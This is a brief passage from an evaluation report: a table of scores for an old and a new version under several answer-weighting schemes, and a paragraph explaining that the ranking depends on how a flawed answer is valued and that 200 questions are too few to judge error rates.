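| 1, 0.5, 0, −1 (main result) | 0.575 | 0.6075 | +0.0325 |
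| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.675 | 0.7325 | +0.0575 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, −3 | 0.375 | 0.3575 | −0.0175 |
| 1, 0.9, 0, −1 | 0.675 | 0.6735 | −0.0015 |

The result also depends on the value of a flawed answer, as the last row shows. The old version scores higher if a flawed answer is worth more than about 0.88, because much of the new version's gain comes from turning flawed answers into high ones. A fair summary is that the new version gives more high answers, but 200 questions are too few to tell whether it also makes more errors.
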